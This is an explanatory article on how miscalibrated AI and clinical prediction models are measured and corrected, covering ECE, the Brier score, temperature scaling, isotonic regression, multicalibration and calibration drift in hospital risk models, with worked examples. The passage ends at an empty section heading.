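# Remedies for miscalibrated AI models: recalibration, retraining, external checking and human review

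## What miscalibration is and what each remedy changes

Many AI models attach a probability to their output. A hospital model gives each patient a risk of falling ill, and a chatbot can give a confidence level for an answer on request. A model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A model is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, and underconfident if it is lower. Both are forms of miscalibration, which matters because people and software act on these probabilities.

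Judging whether a model is calibrated takes many forecasts. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, illustrate this with the British weather service's account of its own forecasts. Over a long run of days with an 80% forecast of rain, rain should fall on about 80% of them, so a single dry day is not an error. For a language model, the result also depends on which measure of confidence is checked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model computes internally for each piece of text from its verbalized confidence, the figure it writes when a user asks. Either can be well calibrated when the other is not, and users normally see only the written figure.

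The study of calibration began with weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score for rain forecasts that forecasters could not improve by pretending to be certain. He also examined a series of 85 forecasts whose probabilities were related to how often it rained but did not match it, and advised the forecaster to "modify or adjust his scale", which amounts to recalibration. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem around 2000. Reporting calibration is still not routine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

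### Measuring the gap

Take a model that has answered 1,000 questions. It gave 500 answers at 95% confidence, and 400 of those (80%) were right. It gave the other 500 at 85% confidence, and 300 of those (60%) were right. The commonest summary of such a record is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size:

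ECE = Σ (group size / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The gaps here are 0.15 and 0.25, each on half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20.

That figure depends on how the analyst groups the answers. Software usually sorts confidences into bins of equal width, and gaps of opposite sign inside one bin cancel. If all the 85% answers had been right, two separate groups would give an ECE of 0.15, but a single bin from 80% to 100% would have an average confidence of 90%, an accuracy of 90% and an ECE of zero. A similar effect appeared in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a test of a language-model classifier called Jev that looks for misbehaviour by other AI systems. Its ECE was only 0.047 over all benchmarks together, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168, where a perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.074. Language models also favour a few round numbers, which makes their ECE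 sensitive to the number of bins. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of GPT-5.2 on a standard multiple-choice exam shifted by up to about 13% when the number of bins went from 10 to 20, because most of its confidences sat at values such as 90, 95 and 100.

An ECE of zero is also easy to get. A model that assigned 70% confidence to each of the 1,000 answers would have one, since 700 are right, but its confidence scores would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

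The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

At 95% confidence a right answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.95² = 0.9025, which averages out at 0.1825 over the 500. The 85% answers average 0.3025. The whole set therefore scores 0.2425, and lower is better. (Brier's own version summed over both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so gave twice today's figure.)

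What recommends this score is that it is a proper scoring rule: stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on what the model states, and it is zero when p equals q, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Under the plain distance |p − y|, for example, the expected penalty for an answer with an 80% chance of being right is 0.32 if the model states 80% but only 0.20 if it states 100%, so the model scores better by overstating its confidence. Some developers have built training rewards on the Brier score because it removes this incentive.

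The same equation splits the score into a calibration part, (p − q)², and a remainder, q(1 − q). Averaged over the 1,000 answers, these are 0.0425 and 0.20, which add up to the 0.2425 above.

### Good ranking with the wrong numbers

Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, the right answer scores higher 38% of the time and the two tie 48% of the time, so the AUROC is about 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Changing the 95% scores to 80% and the 85% scores to 60% would leave the AUROC at 0.62, because only the order of the scores matters.

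A model can rank patients well and still give badly wrong probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a British validation study that compared two models of ten-year heart risk on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the older Framingham model. QRISK2 was well calibrated, while the Framingham version overstated risk. At the usual treatment cutoff of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham version 206. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the Framingham version and sent nearly twice as many men for treatment, many of them with an actual risk below the cutoff.

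Optimizing for calibration alone can make a model's predictions worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined histogram binning, a recalibration method that earlier researchers had praised for its low calibration error on image classifiers. The method replaces every score in a bin with the share of positive cases in that bin, so images in the same bin get identical scores even if the model had scored them differently. In the version at issue, the calibration part of the Brier score fell, but the overall Brier score more than doubled, and accuracy on the harder of two image sets dropped from 77.5% to 48.3%. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve to the scores, kept accuracy almost intact.

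The Brier score can mislead too, because its remainder depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models 200 four-choice questions and compared them with a guesser who picks at random and states 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the paper counts this among its evidence that accuracy and calibration diverge. But doing worse than the guesser doesn't by itself show miscalibration. The model in the running example would still do worse after perfect recalibration, with a score of 0.20, because q(1 − q) is larger at 60% than at 25%. A score above 0.25, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367, does show miscalibration, because q(1 − q) can never exceed 0.25.

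### Why moving the cutoff is not a repair

Suppose someone acts on a model's answers, gaining 1 when an answer is right and losing 3 when it is wrong. If an answer has a chance q of being right, acting on it brings q − 3(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above 75%. Below that, it is better for the model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer instead of guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose writing such scoring rules into the tests that developers use. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. Most current tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining.

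Both 95% and 85% are above the 75% cutoff, so a system that relies on stated confidence acts on every answer. The 95% answers gain 100 points, but the 85% answers, which are right only 60% of the time, lose 300. An easy fix is to raise the cutoff to 90%. The system then drops the 85% answers and gains 100 points overall, the most these scores allow for this one decision.

But the next user will still get the same wrong probabilities. Anyone who adds up the stated chances of error will expect 100 mistakes in the 1,000 answers, when there will be 300. Users who weigh mistakes differently also get poor results, as the table shows. It compares the fixed cutoff with recalibration, which fits a function to convert a model's scores into better probabilities without changing the model. Here the function turns 95% into 80% and 85% into 60%.

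| | ECE | Brier score | Total gain if a mistake costs 1 | if it costs 3 | if it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence as it stands | 0.20 | 0.2425 | 400 | −200 | −500 |
| Cutoff fixed at 90% | 0.20 | 0.2425 | 300 | 100 | −500 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0 | 0.20 | 400 | 100 | 0 |

When a mistake loses only 1 point, the fixed cutoff rejects useful answers. When a mistake loses 9 points, acting on an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Answers with a stated confidence of 95% still pass, but acting on them loses 500 points. Recalibrated confidence leads to the right decision in every column.

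One can refit a cutoff whenever the harm from each kind of error changes. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-chosen cutoff does exactly as well as recalibration for a single decision, provided that higher scores go with higher true rates. They add that it saves no work, since finding the right cutoff takes the same estimate of true rates that recalibration needs. Recalibration also needs to be done only once, because it "optimises all possible decision rules in one go", as Silva Filho and colleagues write. Training a model to abstain under a single fixed penalty has the same limitation as a fixed cutoff. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that such training builds one attitude to risk into the model, and a user who weighs errors differently cannot change it by asking.

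### Four remedies

Recalibration removes the 0.0425 and leaves the 0.20. The model's 80% confidence on 500 answers is now accurate, so its owner knows that about 100 of them are wrong but can't tell which. Perez-Lebel and colleagues attribute part of this remainder to grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same confidence to cases with different true chances of being right. For example, half of the 80% answers might be arithmetic and always right, while the other half concern case law and are right 60% of the time. A model that separated the two would cut the average score on those 500 from 0.16 to 0.12. The rest of the remainder is uncertainty that no model could remove with the same information. Reducing the 0.20 therefore takes a better model, an external check or review by a capable person.

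Recalibration changes only the probabilities a model reports. It needs very little computing and a calibration set of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. Some neural networks need only temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number. The gain can be large when the fault is simple. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* studied heart complications in children with Kawasaki disease. The developers had deliberately repeated rare cases in the training data, and the model then predicted about 18 times as many complications as occurred. Shifting all the predicted risks by one constant lowered the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022, although the highest risks stayed too high.

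Such a correction works only while new cases resemble the calibration set. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to fit a model and the cases it now receives, can spoil calibration in ways that are hard to predict. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries developed on patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, its predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme, although the higher disease rate there, 44%, might have suggested they would be too low. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

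The last step, retraining, changes the model's own parameters, either by refitting on new data or by training with a different objective. It can improve discrimination, which recalibration at best preserves, but it needs access to the model, more data and more money. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, notes that better discrimination usually takes better predictors or a new model and is considerably harder to achieve than better calibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues compared the options on hate-speech detection, using six models and 14 datasets. Elaborate recalibration methods did no better than plain isotonic regression. Retraining a model's last layer or training a second model on top of the original gave better decisions than any recalibration method, though one version of the second approach took about 10 million times as much computing as isotonic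 regression. Whether the extra computing is worth it depends on how much of the loss is grouping loss, and the ECE gives almost no indication of that.

An external check adds evidence without changing the model. It tests an answer against something other than the model's own judgement, such as a document, a database or a proof checker. If a reliable source could settle a random half of the 1,000 answers, the remaining 0.20 would fall to 0.10, which no adjustment of the confidences could achieve. The check requires a source that covers the question. Kalai and colleagues observe that when a search finds nothing, grading a model on right answers alone still rewards guessing.

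Deferral passes a case from the model to a person, who then decides it. This takes skilled people's time, so the owner has to choose which cases to send. A good ranking of cases by confidence is enough for that choice. Jev's probabilities were miscalibrated within most benchmarks, yet keeping only the more confident half of its decisions raised median accuracy from 79% to 93%, and the other half could go to a reviewer. Deciding how many cases to review requires calibrated probabilities. In the running example, the stated confidence implies 75 mistakes among the answers given with 85% confidence, but a reviewer would find 200. Among the answers given with 95% confidence, it implies only 25 mistakes, so an owner might reasonably leave them unreviewed, but there are actually 100.

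## An image classifier corrected by one number

Temperature scaling recalibrates a neural network by dividing all of its raw scores by one number. It became the usual recalibration method for neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed how well it worked. It remains the most widely used method, according to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026).

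Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks, but Guo and colleagues later found that newer networks were poorly calibrated. They tested LeNet and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network with a 1998 design, had an ECE of 0.049. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers, was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy and its ECE was 0.165. Dividing its scores by a suitable number cut the ECE to 0.013 without changing any of its predicted classes. They also tested other networks on photographs of birds, cars, house numbers and everyday objects, and on news articles and film reviews, where the ECE before correction was typically between 0.04 and 0.10.

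### How temperature scaling works

A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Temperature scaling adds one step before this, dividing every score by the same number T, the temperature:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

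Suppose a network gives a photograph the scores 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. At a temperature of T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The probability of cat is therefore 54.6/58.3, or 94%. Dividing the scores by T = 2 gives 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 74% for cat, 16% for dog and 10% for fox. The classes stay in the same order at any temperature, so accuracy cannot change. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

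The developer chooses the T that minimises the log loss on a calibration set. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For example, 100 calibration photographs might all have the scores 4, 1 and 0, with the top class correct for 74 of them, the second for 16 and the third for 10. At T = 1 the log loss is 0.95, mostly because confident mistakes have such large losses. A photograph whose second class is correct has a loss of 3.07, compared with only 0.07 for one whose top class is correct. The log loss falls to 0.75 at T = 2 and rises to 0.78 at T = 3. The best value is very close to 2, where the network gives the top class a probability of 74%, the same as the share of photographs for which that class is correct. Real photographs have different scores and the same T must be used for all of them, but finding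 it still takes a fraction of a second.

One number can only make a network more confident or less confident across the board. That was enough because most of the miscalibration was of this simple kind. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers came out nearly equal. (Language models may need more flexibility, and *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* predicts a separate temperature for each token, or piece of text.)

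### Why the larger networks were overconfident

Developers train classifiers on log loss too. Once a network gets nearly all its training images right, further training can still lower the loss by pushing the scores apart. Doubling the scores 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 94% to 99.7% and cuts the loss on a right answer from 0.066 to 0.003. A larger network can fit its training images more closely in this way, but its confidence also rises on new images, some of which it gets wrong.

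Guo and colleagues found that late in training, a 110-layer ResNet's log loss on test images got worse while its error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was becoming more accurate while its probabilities got worse. ECE also rose with more layers, wider layers, batch normalization (a technique that rescales signals inside a network to speed up training) and a weaker penalty on large parameters. The researchers did not claim that any of these causes overconfidence.

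*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that the newest designs, such as Vision Transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated on distorted ones. Some more recent models are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.094 for one of them, ConvNeXt, which classified 86.2% of its test photographs correctly. Temperature scaling corrects underconfidence equally well, using a T below 1, and reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

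### Methods with more freedom

Platt scaling is an older method for yes-or-no predictions. It converts a raw score z into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))) and fits the two numbers a and b by log loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which b is zero. The offset b matters when all of a model's predicted risks are too high, because dividing the scores by a temperature only moves every probability towards 50% or away from it and cannot lower them all. The Kawasaki disease model needed an offset because it predicted about 18 times too many complications.

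Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the share of positive cases in its bin, without fitting a formula. Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it chooses where the steps fall from the data and never lets them go down. If 70% of cases are positive in one group and 60% in the equally large group with the next higher scores, it merges the two at 65%. Both methods can correct distortions of almost any shape, such as overconfidence at the top of a model's range combined with underconfidence in the middle.

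Binning and isotonic regression are more flexible than temperature and Platt scaling, so they need more data. A bin with 100 examples and a true rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and every other bin needs about as many examples to be that precise. Isotonic regression is least reliable at the ends of the range. If the three highest-scoring calibration examples all happen to be positive, it assigns 100% to every later case that scores as high, yet three in a row will be positive about half the time even when the true rate is 80%. Temperature and Platt scaling seldom overfit, but they can if a very accurate model makes no mistakes on a small calibration set. With temperature scaling, the log loss then keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, which pushes the corrected confidence to 100%.

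The number of classes also matters, because the usual extension of binning and isotonic regression fits a separate function for each class. CIFAR-100 has 5,000 calibration photographs, so each function has about 50 positive examples. The table gives some of the ECEs that Guo and colleagues measured, including those for matrix scaling, which replaces each score with a weighted sum of all the scores plus an offset.

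| Network and task | Classes | Calibration examples | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeLSTM, film reviews | 2 | 872 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| DAN, Reuters news | 8 | 1,097 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.132 |
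| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 200 | 2,897 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.211 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.048 | did not converge |

With two classes, fewer than 900 examples were enough for every method. With 100 classes, matrix scaling fits 10,100 numbers from 5,000 photographs, and it made ResNet-110's calibration worse. The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated, and most of the corrections increased its calibration error.

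Hekler and colleagues found that a version of isotonic regression that never changes the predicted class beat temperature scaling on ImageNet for every network they tried. On four collections of medical images, however, temperature scaling was more reliable. A shortage of data may partly explain this, since the smallest collection had only about 800 images, though the largest had more than 110,000.

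### When the images change

Guo and colleagues assumed that later images would resemble the calibration set. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when later images differ from it. They fitted T on clean photographs and then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. On CIFAR-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-100 but with ten classes, temperature scaling still cut the median ECE from 0.127 to 0.049, but a quarter of the distorted sets had an ECE above 0.180 even after the correction. When they randomly replaced some entries in records of clicks on online advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

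The formula uses only the scores and T, so it cannot adjust for blur. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 always give 74%, even if the classifier is right about only half of the blurred photographs with those scores.

Correcting a model's underconfidence can worsen its calibration on distorted images. Distortion generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it brings an underconfident model closer to calibration but can make a corrected one overconfident. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling, fitted on clean photographs, raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of a model called EVA by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest.

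Temperature scaling failed even more starkly on satellite images obscured by cloud. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) built land-image classifiers on 16 pretrained networks, fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset and then added simulated cloud. On two of the datasets, cloud raised the ECE from about 0.02 to 0.44 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and to 0.25 for networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Under the heaviest cloud, only 15% of the answers were right, but the classifiers were still so confident that abstaining at low confidence would have removed almost none of the answers.

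An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks, stays better calibrated in most tests. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, an ensemble of ten networks lowered the 75th-percentile ECE across the distorted sets from 0.180 to 0.110, but required ten times as much computation. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar benefit on eight tasks with real changes, such as new hospital scanners and different staining of tissue samples. They got the best results by starting from large pretrained models, temperature-scaling each one and then averaging. Ensembles did not fix the calibration of the satellite classifiers, however. Lehmann and colleagues left the pretrained networks fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, so the members of each ensemble probably made the same errors.

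For an owner with a single model, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend adding unrelated pictures to the calibration set. They used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as there were calibration images. This improved calibration on changed images, even for medical scans, but often worsened it on familiar ones. An owner who has labelled examples from the new conditions can refit the correction instead, as hospitals do for risk models when their patients change over time.

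### When people disagree about the label

Log loss needs a correct class for every calibration example, and developers often take it from a majority vote. If 60 of 100 people say that one sentence follows from another and 40 say it doesn't, the majority label records only the winning answer. A network that can predict the winning answer will look well calibrated at 100% confidence, although 40% of people would disagree with it.

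In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured how fitting to single labels affects temperature scaling. The study used photographs each labelled by about 51 people, and pairs of sentences with 100 judgments each on whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each of nine combinations of model and dataset, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the full spread of human answers, then compared their Brier scores against that spread. The single-label temperature scored worse every time, by between 0.002 and 0.134. The average gap was 0.003 for photographs, where people mostly agree, and 0.079 for sentence pairs. Isotonic regression left gaps of similar size, so the problem is not limited to temperature scaling.

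Some of the gap for sentences probably comes from distribution shift. Researchers had assembled the collection of sentence pairs for its ambiguity. Dogah fitted the first temperature on a separate validation set but the second on half of that collection.

Dogah also concludes that the gap grows with model size, but the evidence for this is weak. For photographs it rose only from 0.002 to 0.003 as the networks grew from 11 million to 44 million parameters. The sentence pairs came from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and gave opposite results:

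| Model, smallest first | Accuracy on SNLI pairs | Brier gap | Accuracy on MNLI pairs | Brier gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 75% | 0.045 | 50% | 0.134 |
| BERT-base | 71% | 0.050 | 53% | 0.119 |
| BERT-large | 53% | 0.053 | 52% | 0.074 |

On the SNLI pairs, the gap grew with size, but accuracy also fell sharply, so either size or the drop in accuracy could explain the wider gap. On the MNLI pairs, the gap shrank. Dogah sets that result aside because accuracy was near chance, yet random guessing among three answers would be right only a third of the time.

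Majority-vote labels hide disagreement among annotators. Dogah proposes collecting several labels per calibration example and fitting the correction to their distribution. A single label per example from a randomly chosen annotator would lead to the same temperature, given enough examples, because the log loss averaged over random annotators equals the log loss against the whole distribution of answers.

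### Calibrated on average, wrong for a group

Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. It is right on 680 of the 800 X-rays of adults (85%) but only 120 of the 200 X-rays of children (60%). For a doctor who treats children, the model is badly overconfident. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it gives cases with the same scores the same probability, whoever the patient is.

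With two separate groups, the owner can fit a correction for each, but real groups overlap. A patient may be a child, a girl and a patient of a particular clinic, and correcting the probabilities for children can miscalibrate those for girls. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration to handle overlapping groups in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. The owner lists the groups to protect, possibly thousands of them, and chooses a tolerance α. A model is multicalibrated if, in every listed group and at every predicted probability, the true rate is within α of the prediction, apart from a small fraction of cases.

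Their procedure makes one correction at a time. It looks for a group and a probability level where the gap exceeds α, such as children with predictions of 80%, and moves those predictions to the observed rate. It then searches again, since the change may have opened a gap in an overlapping group, and stops when no gap exceeds α.

The search has to end because every correction lowers the average squared error, also called the Brier score. Moving a fraction w of all predictions by a distance d to their true rate lowers it by wd². Correcting the children's X-rays from 80% to 60% lowers it by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008, and moving the adults' to 85% lowers it by another 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002, so the score falls from 0.16 to 0.15. Squared error cannot go below zero, so only a limited number of corrections of this size are possible. For the same reason, protecting the groups reduces accuracy only slightly,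 if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated model can match the squared error of any given model to within 6α.

The expense is in labelled data. Estimating a rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 examples. If a group makes up 5% of all cases and its predictions spread evenly over ten probability levels, each level holds 0.5% of the cases, so the owner needs about 50,000 labelled examples in total. The satellite study fitted its temperatures on 400. Reusing the same examples for many corrections also invites overfitting, because each correction depends on the results of earlier ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with methods from differential privacy, which limit how much any single example can affect the result. The number of examples that guarantees success then grows in proportion to

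log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Adding groups is cheap: going from a thousand to a million only doubles the requirement. Precision is expensive, since halving α multiplies it by about 45. These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular model may need far less. Computing time grows in direct proportion to the number of groups unless they have a structure that allows a faster search.

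Multicalibration protects only groups that the recorded data can identify. If a bank's records contain nothing that distinguishes the reliable borrowers in a poor district from their neighbours, the procedure assigns the district's average risk to all of them.

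## A kidney-injury model that drifted for nine years

A model that is well calibrated when a hospital adopts it can gradually become miscalibrated without anyone changing it, which is called calibration drift. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, measured this drift in US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They used admissions from 2003 to build seven models of a patient's risk of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) during a hospital stay. They tested the unchanged models on admissions from each of the next nine years.

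The models ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but their predicted risks were too high. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of patients who suffered a kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still used the 2003 average would predict 77 injuries per 1,000 admissions when only 62 occurred. Patients were also older, and more had a history of cancer or diabetes, which probably raised the predictions further.

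A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the calibration drift. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration also drifted early in several other systems while AUROC stayed acceptable. The drift was more closely associated with missing or late input data than with changes in the patients.

### Which models drifted most

All seven kidney models overpredicted injury. The regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, overpredicted more as the years passed. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the neural network overpredicted by a small, stable amount. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the falling injury rate. The gap between the two kinds of model opened as the associations between individual risk factors and injury changed.

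Part of the explanation may be that a model can be right on average just because its errors cancel out. If it overstates the risk for diabetics and understates it for everyone else, its average is correct only while the share of diabetics stays the same. A flexible model that gets both groups right is less affected by such a change. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same VA data, also covered models that predict death within 30 days of admission. Among those, the random forest and neural network were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients, but so was a regression with a penalty on large coefficients.

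The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes a study of hospital readmission with the opposite result. Logistic regression stayed well calibrated over time, while random forests and boosted trees gave risks that were too extreme. The type of model is therefore a poor guide to how often it will need updating.

### What the calibration intercept and slope reveal

Logistic regression, the commonest kind of medical risk model, works with odds. A risk of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the natural logarithm of that, −1.39, is the log-odds. The model computes the log-odds of a patient's risk p from characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on:

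ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The intercept b₀ sets the general level of risk, and each coefficient sets the weight of one characteristic. To check the model on new patients, an analyst fits a second logistic regression to their outcomes, with the model's own log-odds as the only input:

corrected log-odds = calibration intercept + calibration slope × original log-odds

This is Platt scaling applied to log-odds. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, for example, the correction takes the square root of the odds, so a stated 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3) and 10% becomes 25%.

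A negative intercept indicates that the predicted risks are generally too high, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains. This reading is safest when the analyst fixes the slope at 1. When the analyst estimates both numbers, they have to be read together, because the intercept alone gives the correction only for a stated risk of 50%. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used US patients to test a model of death within a year of a lung transplant. It had an intercept of −0.754 and a slope of 0.791, which together turn a stated risk of 5% into about 4%, 18% into 12% and 40% into 25%.

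### Correcting EuroSCORE

EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and surgeons use it when they discuss an operation's risks with a patient. Its developers published it in 1999 as a simple additive score and brought out a logistic version a few years later. Van Calster and colleagues summarize the logistic version's record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths | 
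|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

Predicted risk rose because the patients were older and sicker, while deaths fell as care improved. The two trends may be connected, since better anaesthesia and aftercare may have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery* (Hickey et al., 2013), which analysed the operations, attributes much of the miscalibration to the model not adjusting for the falling baseline risk.

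The averages at the end of the period give a rough correction to the intercept:

ln(0.028/0.972) − ln(0.076/0.924) = −3.55 + 2.50 = −1.05

Lowering the log-odds by 1.05 multiplies the odds by 0.35. A stated risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, which fall to 0.0875, or a risk of about 8%. A stated risk of 5% becomes 1.8%, and one of 50% becomes 26%.

This is an approximation, because shifting each patient's risk and then averaging gives a different result from shifting the average. Suppose 90% of patients had a stated risk of 4% and the other 10% had a stated risk of 40%, which also averages 7.6%. A shift of −1.05 would lower the average only to 3.2%. Reaching 2.8% would take a shift of about −1.20, which would change a stated risk of 20% to 7%. An owner with the individual records would fit the shift to them directly and could also check whether the slope needs changing.

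### How much to re-estimate

The possible updates form a sequence in which each step re-estimates more of the model than the one before:

1. **Intercept only.** One new number raises or lowers every patient's log-odds by the same amount.
2. **Intercept and slope.** A second number also stretches or shrinks the differences between patients.
3. **Selected coefficients.** The owner re-estimates the weights of a few risk factors, for example after a new treatment has made one of them less dangerous.
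4. **Full refit.** The owner re-estimates the intercept and every coefficient on new data.
5. **New predictors.** The owner also adds information that the original model lacked, such as a new blood test.

The first two are recalibration, which cannot rescue a model that ranks patients badly, and the others are forms of retraining.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applied three of these updates to a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth. The table shows some of the resulting coefficients.

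| | Original | Intercept only | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second treatment cycle, compared with first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| Sperm injection instead of ordinary IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

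The intercept-only update changed very little, so the predictions were already about right on average. Fitting a slope multiplied every coefficient by about 0.75. Only the full refit could remove the apparent benefit of sperm injection or reverse the sign for male infertility.

Such reversals can be real changes or noise, and the right update depends on which they are. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, warns that simple recalibration works less well when the effects of risk factors differ between the old and new patients. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated 2,592 combinations of sample size and shift. Correcting only the intercept worked poorly when the effects of risk factors had changed.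 Correcting the slope as well gave more variable calibration, because it requires estimating another number from the same data.

### Tests for choosing an update

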